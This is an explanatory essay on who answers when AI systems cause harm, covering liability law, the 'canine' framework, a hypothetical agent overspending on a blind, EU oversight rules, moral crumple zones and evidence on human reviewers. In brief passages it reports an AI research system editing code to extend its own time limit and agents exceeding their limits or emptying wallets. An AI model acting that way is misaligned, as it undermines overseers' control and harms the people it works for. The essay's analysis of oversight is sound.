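California has banned the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (known to lawyers as AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts, a law firm, links the section to the supposed IBM training page, reasoning that if computers can't be accountable, the people who build and use them must be.

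The section doesn't make anyone liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. Suppose a developer is sued over an agent's strange behaviour. The developer can no longer use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but can still argue, often from the same facts, that no careful developer could have predicted the behaviour. The ban is probably most useful against defendants who would otherwise rely on autonomy alone. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) discuss a Stanford white paper that reaches the same conclusion without a special statute, arguing that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. Connecticut passed a narrower ban that took effect in October 2026. According to Mills, it stops employers from using AI as a defence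 against discrimination claims.

The federal government has relied on liability to keep AI safe without settling who is liable. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. The main federal anti-hacking law requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that agents could therefore do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable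 under current law".

Members of Congress have proposed different remedies. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. It also covers Graham's "AI agent operators", the people who run the agents, and includes criminal penalties. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, who would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. EconoTimes, in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), expects more bills after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

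### Pomeranians and wolves

Trahan's draft uses strict liability, which makes people pay for harm without proof of fault. The law has long applied it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals. The person who sues has to show only that the defendant was responsible for the activity and that it caused the harm. The rule suits AI because it avoids arguments about what anyone could have foreseen, but legislators have to decide which systems are dangerous enough for it to apply. If they include too many, they make developers liable even for harm that results from foolish uses of a chatbot. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different liability rules for different uses of AI, and think the insurance available should influence how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

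Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI agents the way medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. Their "canine" framework rates agents on domesticity, which is how far a system responds to a responsible person or organisation, and dangerousness, which is how much harm it can do. For example, access to money makes an agent more dangerous. The examples come mostly from Weinstock's interview in Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

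| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | *Pomeranian:* Air Canada's chatbot | *Fox:* an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | *Pit bull:* a military AI system, or one that prioritises emergency patients | *Wolf:* an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

Someone bitten by a Pomeranian or a pit bull can sue the owner, though a pit bull's owner should also have to train and restrain it. Someone bitten by a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock thinks AI agents could become like wolves when thousands of them delegate work to one another, until no one can trace the harm to any human instruction. Agents that someone started and then forgot could also be wolves in this sense, and he compares them to stray dogs.

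The framework is a good way to decide how strict the rules should be for a system with an owner. It is weaker for systems without one, where people need it most, because calling a system a wolf doesn't identify anyone to compensate its victims. It also combines control and ownership in one scale, although a system can be out of control and still have an obvious owner. In 2026 some agents exceeded their limits in ways that surprised the companies running them, but everyone knew which companies those were. For deciding who pays, such agents belong with the pit bulls because they have identifiable owners.

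An AI agent may be more like a wolf that escaped from a zoo than a wild wolf, because somebody started it or started whatever created it. Britain's Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable without fault, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a similar law for people who release AI agents. It also notes that if agents misbehave rarely and at random, users can hardly know that theirs is dangerous. The Animals Act deals with this problem by classifying whole species as dangerous. A tiger's keeper is liable even without knowing that this particular tiger bites, whereas a dog's owner is normally liable without fault only if they knew of that dog's dangerous habits. Legislators could likewise classify all agents able to move other people's money as dangerous.

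This still leaves agents whose owners have died, hidden or gone bankrupt. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without a digital collar that identifies its owner, and that a shop could let such agents browse but not buy. He also mentions giving AI systems a legal status that would let people sue them, but this would help only if the systems had money. A more ordinary remedy would be a fund paid for by insurers, like the ones that compensate victims of untraced drivers in many countries. The fund would compensate people even when the agent's owner could not be found or could not pay, although the people running it would know nothing about why the agent had caused the harm.

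### Ana buys a blind

Suppose Ana lives in the EU and asks a personal AI agent to buy a ready-made blind for her kitchen window, for no more than €50. The agent has access to her card and her account with an online shop. It orders a made-to-measure blind in the wrong size for €650, and Ana finds out when it arrives. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover goods made to the customer's specifications.

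The shop will probably keep the €650. It received an order from Ana's account with her card, and had no reason to think she didn't want the blind. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. Ana would have a better case if the shop's page misled the agent about the price or the right to return the blind. Frankfurt Kurnit also asks whether consumers have received notice and given informed consent when only their agents have seen the seller's terms. Courts haven't settled this. Her bank would normally refund an unauthorised payment, but she gave the agent her card, so the bank may argue that she authorised this one.

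A shop that forbids AI agents may be able to keep them out. In March 2026 a US court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon users' accounts, even though the users had given it permission. According to PYMNTS, the court thought the agent also needed Amazon's authorisation, and the case is now on appeal. But that dispute is about access, not about who pays once a shop has accepted Ana's order and cut the blind.

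Ana's best claim is against the company that provides the agent. She has a contract with it, and if the company advertised spending limits, it has not supplied what it promised. She doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the purchase. The company may point to a term that limits its liability to a month's subscription, but European consumer law often makes such terms ineffective. It may also argue that her instruction was unclear. If she wrote "get me a blind for the kitchen, around 50", the agent could have taken 50 to be a width in centimetres, and Ana might have to bear some of the loss. The company holds the record of her instruction, which will matter a great deal.

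The developer of the underlying model is furthest from Ana, who has no contract with it. Because she has lost only money, a negligence claim would be difficult and the Product Liability Directive wouldn't apply. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) places the most important remaining gaps in liability with model developers. The agent provider might recover what it paid Ana from the developer, if their contract allows it. As Frankfurt Kurnit notes, such contracts don't bind consumers, so the provider can't send Ana to the developer instead.

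The loss should therefore usually fall on the agent provider, which can set a firm spending limit or ask Ana to confirm any purchase above €50. It should fall on Ana if she gave careless instructions or switched off those protections, and on the shop if it misled her agent. In practice, the provider might refund €650 to avoid an argument, or Ana might give up because a lawsuit would cost more than the blind. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would create federal rules for consumer agents in the United States, so American buyers may eventually have clearer rights.

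### Damages without reasons

If the provider refunds the money without comment, Ana is fully compensated but still doesn't know whether the agent will do the same thing next week. Moffatt learned almost as little, because the airline didn't explain why the chatbot gave the wrong advice. Rivers didn't need to explain it either, since the airline was liable whatever the reason. Companies that expect to lose can also settle, often without admitting anything and on condition that the other side keeps quiet.

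Strict liability gives victims the best chance of being paid, but it may also make them least likely to get an explanation. If a developer has to pay whether or not it was careful, a court doesn't need to ask why it released the model. A negligence claim at least gives defendants a reason to explain what precautions they took, and courts can force them to hand over documents. Punitive damages, like the $200 million in *Benavides*, also express condemnation, which compensation does not. But these benefits are by-products of a dispute about money, and most people with a small loss will never bring a claim.

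The US government has also asked AI companies to account for themselves whether or not anyone sues. Eastland reports that in October 2026 the government's AI task force told them to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and threatened unspecified consequences. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These promises build on voluntary commitments that companies signed in September.

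Auditors can ask a company to justify its precautions before anyone gets hurt, which a court can rarely do. They can also examine a fault that costs a million people five euros each, too little for any of them to sue over. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. Until then, auditors will have no common standard to check those controls against. An auditor with enough power could be a forum in Bovens's sense, but Ana couldn't ask it why her agent bought the blind, and it would have no duty to tell her if it found out.

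## Does naming a human in charge keep someone answerable?

The company behind Ana's shopping agent could give her someone to question by putting a person in charge of the agent. This is the most common way organisations respond to worries about AI. They name an owner for each system or have somebody review its results. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* calls for a named owner to be accountable for each agent's behaviour, and McKee wants a named person on every consequential decision.

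Most of the 29 experts on a panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group opposed treating agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles, Elizabeth Renieris and colleagues, who wrote up the results, advise organisations to "Name a human accountable for every decision". They also recommend that organisations "Govern the system, not the agent", so that developers, the companies that use agents and the people who decide what agents are for all share responsibility. Sharing responsibility among several companies takes contracts and negotiation, so many organisations will probably just name someone, which is quicker.

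### What the law asks of the person in charge

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, including the kind that assessed Ana's claim. Under *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse a result, and stop the system. According to SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*, the overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

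The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as Ana's city, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also tell people like Ana when they use such a system to help make decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the city kept the logs for only six months, it would have none to show a tribunal that heard Ana's appeal after eight months.

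The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

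Even then, the two articles may not help Ana much. They don't mention how much time an overseer needs for each case, though a court could read "support" to include time. They also treat oversight as a way to prevent harm, and neither would require an overseer who failed to prevent it to explain anything to Ana.

British financial regulation makes named managers responsible for areas of business rather than for individual results. Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when few senior bankers had accepted responsibility for their banks' failures. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the bank must file a statement of what that manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalise a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

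In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that TSB checked whether its main supplier was ready. The regulator didn't have to show that Abarca had caused any particular fault. This is a promising model for Ana's department head, who also bought a system from a supplier and could have asked for better tests. But under this regime bank managers answer to regulators, not to the customers who were locked out.

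### The moral crumple zone

A named person may also take the blame for something they could hardly have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her 2019 article, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

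Her main example from aviation is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and near a storm. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and it fell for more than three minutes. The stall warning made matters worse, because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected the reading, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

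Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but criticises accounts that explain the accident by those mistakes alone. Automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them at a very bad moment. She sees a similar pattern in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. An indicator light there showed that the control system had signalled a valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

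A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, unlike agency laundering, in which someone uses a process to hide their own choices. The pilots could have been blamed without any such plan, because the public could easily find out what they had done in the cockpit, while decisions about sensors and training that other people made years before take much longer to explain.

### The crash in Tempe

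On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed her. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

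The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in such cases so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. The car therefore began to slow down and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages, but the investigators concluded that the phone had distracted her. They thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

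The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. A few months earlier, the company had gone from two people in each car to one. Its cameras filmed drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. It had no dedicated safety manager and no adequate way to deal with drivers' tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually drives well. The investigators also criticised Arizona for supervising such tests too loosely.

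Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is often the standard example of a moral crumple zone, but she doesn't fit it perfectly, because she could have watched the road and most people would blame her for not doing so. The case still supports Elish because of how it treated Uber's managers. They had chosen the one-second delay and the single driver, and they could have foreseen that someone who watches a car drive itself for hours will get bored. Vasquez was guilty, but prosecutors charged only her, so the managers never had to defend their decisions in a criminal court.

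### Whom do people blame?

In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments on how people assign blame when humans and machines share control of a car. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. It had two drivers, one who drove and one who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants then said how much each driver was to blame. If only one driver had made a mistake, they blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine had both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with faulty cars, and that legislators should therefore set safety standards.

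Later experiments have had mixed results. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, even when they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people judged crashes caused by automation more harshly than crashes caused by a human. This doesn't strictly contradict Awad's result, because Liu and Du did not ask people to divide blame between two parties who had both erred. The jury in *Benavides* did have to divide responsibility, and assigned most of it to the driver.

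Killoran and Park (2026) suggest in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that organisations can learn from people blaming the AI itself. Complaints such as "I couldn't change what it decided" are a sign that people have lost authority to the system. A housing department could look for such remarks among its caseworkers before any claimant complains.

### Can reviewers catch mistakes?

Organisations sometimes cite their human reviewers as a defence. Killoran and Park discuss a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict wrongly denied elderly patients care that their doctors had approved. The company denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If so, it matters most whether those reviewers were able to disagree with the algorithm.

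Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and may override it when it is right. Green also thinks the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and then blame front-line staff for the results. He proposes that an agency be required to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that any human oversight works, and that the public then be able to review the agency's case.

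Experiments mostly support his doubts. In a study summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova had 292 students at a Swiss technical university predict how other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. They were more willing to use the model if they could adjust its estimates, but they were less likely to intervene when its estimates were worst, so adding a human made the predictions less accurate.

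Two studies from 2025 concern more serious decisions. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI system strongly favoured one group, they followed its preference up to about 90% of the time. In Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model on six patients. For half the doctors, the advice on three patients contained deliberate errors. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so the training that Article 26 requires may not be enough.

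Reviewers do sometimes catch a program's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a program to show some wrong risk scores. The hotline workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to override the program's recommendation. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other evidence to compare with the score.

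Some reviewers may notice a mistake and still let it pass. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that people can treat an algorithm's recommendation as the default, which makes them reluctant to depart from it. For example, a judge may hesitate to release a defendant with a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, people will ask why the judge ignored the score, whereas following it would have drawn less criticism.

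### Defending someone else's decision

Even a worker who can't change a result may have to explain it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. The doctors treated AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. For the bankers, AI was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and they had to tell customers the result. One banker said that customers were "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". Another had seen the system approve one person and refuse a friend in a very similar situation, and could only tell the friend that he didn't know why. Bankers also met customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but had few ways to give the system this information.

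In the third group, AI acted as a manager by scheduling shifts or recommending whom to hire. Workers could go against its recommendations, but one recruiter said that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". Lee and colleagues call the general problem an accountability–authority asymmetry: workers remain accountable for results after authority has moved to the AI.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. Each role also came from a different line of work, such as banking or medicine, which may explain some of the differences better than the AI does. But SmarterArticles reports similar findings from a larger field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues (2026), who followed banks, recruiters and biotechnology companies for several years. Employees came under pressure to simply accept the AI's answer when they had no chance to learn from the people they explained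 decisions to.

In practice, the system Ana's caseworker uses is closer to an arbiter than an assistant, even though its result takes effect only when the caseworker clicks "confirm". Because of that click, the city can tell a court that a human made every decision, even though the caseworker tells Ana that the computer refused her.

AI agents make the asymmetry worse because they take many steps before anyone sees a result. A 2026 paper in *Digital Society*, summarised by SmarterArticles, calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes as a task passes through the steps of a workflow. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined hold users responsible for what an agent produces, however much the agent did by itself.

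Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They think overseers must know what an agent can do, see what it is doing and be able to control it, or they won't know when to intervene, even if they have a pause button. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who saw only the finished results might never have found out. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting mistakes.

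### Control without judgment

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that even a reviewer who has enough time, knows the system well and can easily override it may be applying a standard that isn't their own. In his example, a company trains an AI system on its old hiring records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". A recruiter uses the ranked list to decide whom to interview. She can reject any suggestion, and the company can prove that she approved each choice. But she has accepted someone else's idea of a good employee, or perhaps nobody's, since the system derived it from records she has never examined.

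The recruiter lacks what Walton calls authorship, which means judging the terms of a decision and answering for that judgment. People can fail to exercise authorship when they choose what a system is for, set standards for its output, check the output, act on it, or take responsibility for its final form. Better software doesn't solve the problem, because if the system is usually right, the recruiter has good reason to stop checking and will then miss the cases in which its standard of merit is wrong.

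This seems too demanding if it means that everyone must help set the terms of their own decisions. Judges apply laws they didn't write, and we still expect them to answer for their judgments. But a judge can usually say what a law is for and name the legislature that passed it, while the recruiter may have nobody to name as the person who set the terms she applies. It would probably be enough if she understood the company's definition of "high performer" and could question it, and if somebody else could be asked why the company had chosen it.

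### When can a named person really answer?

The evidence suggests five conditions for keeping a named person answerable. They need time to examine a case, and information that doesn't come only from the system, such as the hotline workers' own records. They need the power to refuse a result without harming themselves. They need to have helped set the system's purpose, or at least have access to someone who did. Finally, they need to answer to a forum that can question them and act on their answers. The investigators in Tempe could question Uber but had no power to punish it.

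| Condition | Ana's caseworker | The department head |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six minutes a file, at eighty files in an eight-hour day | Had months before signing the contract |
| Information | A score and the words "criteria not met" | Can demand tests and records from the vendor, but knows nothing about Ana |
| Power to refuse | Formal, but risky to use | Can change or suspend the system |
| Share in the purpose | None | Chose the system and what it was for |
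| Forum | A supervisor who counts files | The city council, which asks about costs |

The caseworker meets hardly any of these conditions. They could truthfully tell Ana, "I had six minutes and no payslips," but that would mostly explain why they could not properly judge her claim. If the city presented the caseworker as the person responsible for the refusal, it would be using them as a moral crumple zone.

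The department head meets most of them. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the strategic decision-maker, who introduces an algorithm, from the practical one, who oversees its recommendations. The head is the strategic decision-maker and can answer for buying the system, testing it badly and giving caseworkers eighty files a day, but can't give a reason for refusing Ana in particular. Ana also can't make the head reply unless the tribunal or the council can summon the head on her behalf.

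The city could give the caseworker more time for each refusal by letting the system's approvals through without review, much as Australia's immigration department does with student visas. If three quarters of the results were approvals, the same caseworker would have twenty refusals a day and 24 minutes for each, which is long enough to open Ana's payslips. The city would pay some people who weren't entitled to the money, and would have to decide whether it could accept that.

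The city could also check whether caseworkers really use their power to refuse. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* recommends counting how often staff went against an AI system's recommendation in the past six months. At eighty files a day, Ana's caseworker would have confirmed or rejected about 9,600 results in 120 working days. If they had rejected none, the city could hardly claim that a human was making the decisions, since it knows of at least one mistake. More rejections would be more reassuring only if somebody also checked that they were right.

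Naming a person is also of little use if that person can escape questions by changing jobs. The regulator fined Abarca under the Senior Managers Regime even though he had already left TSB. In Australia, nobody could demote or fine the officials who had left the public service before the findings on Robodebt. The department head in Ana's case approved the system a year before Ana applied, and somebody else may have the job by the time a tribunal hears her appeal.
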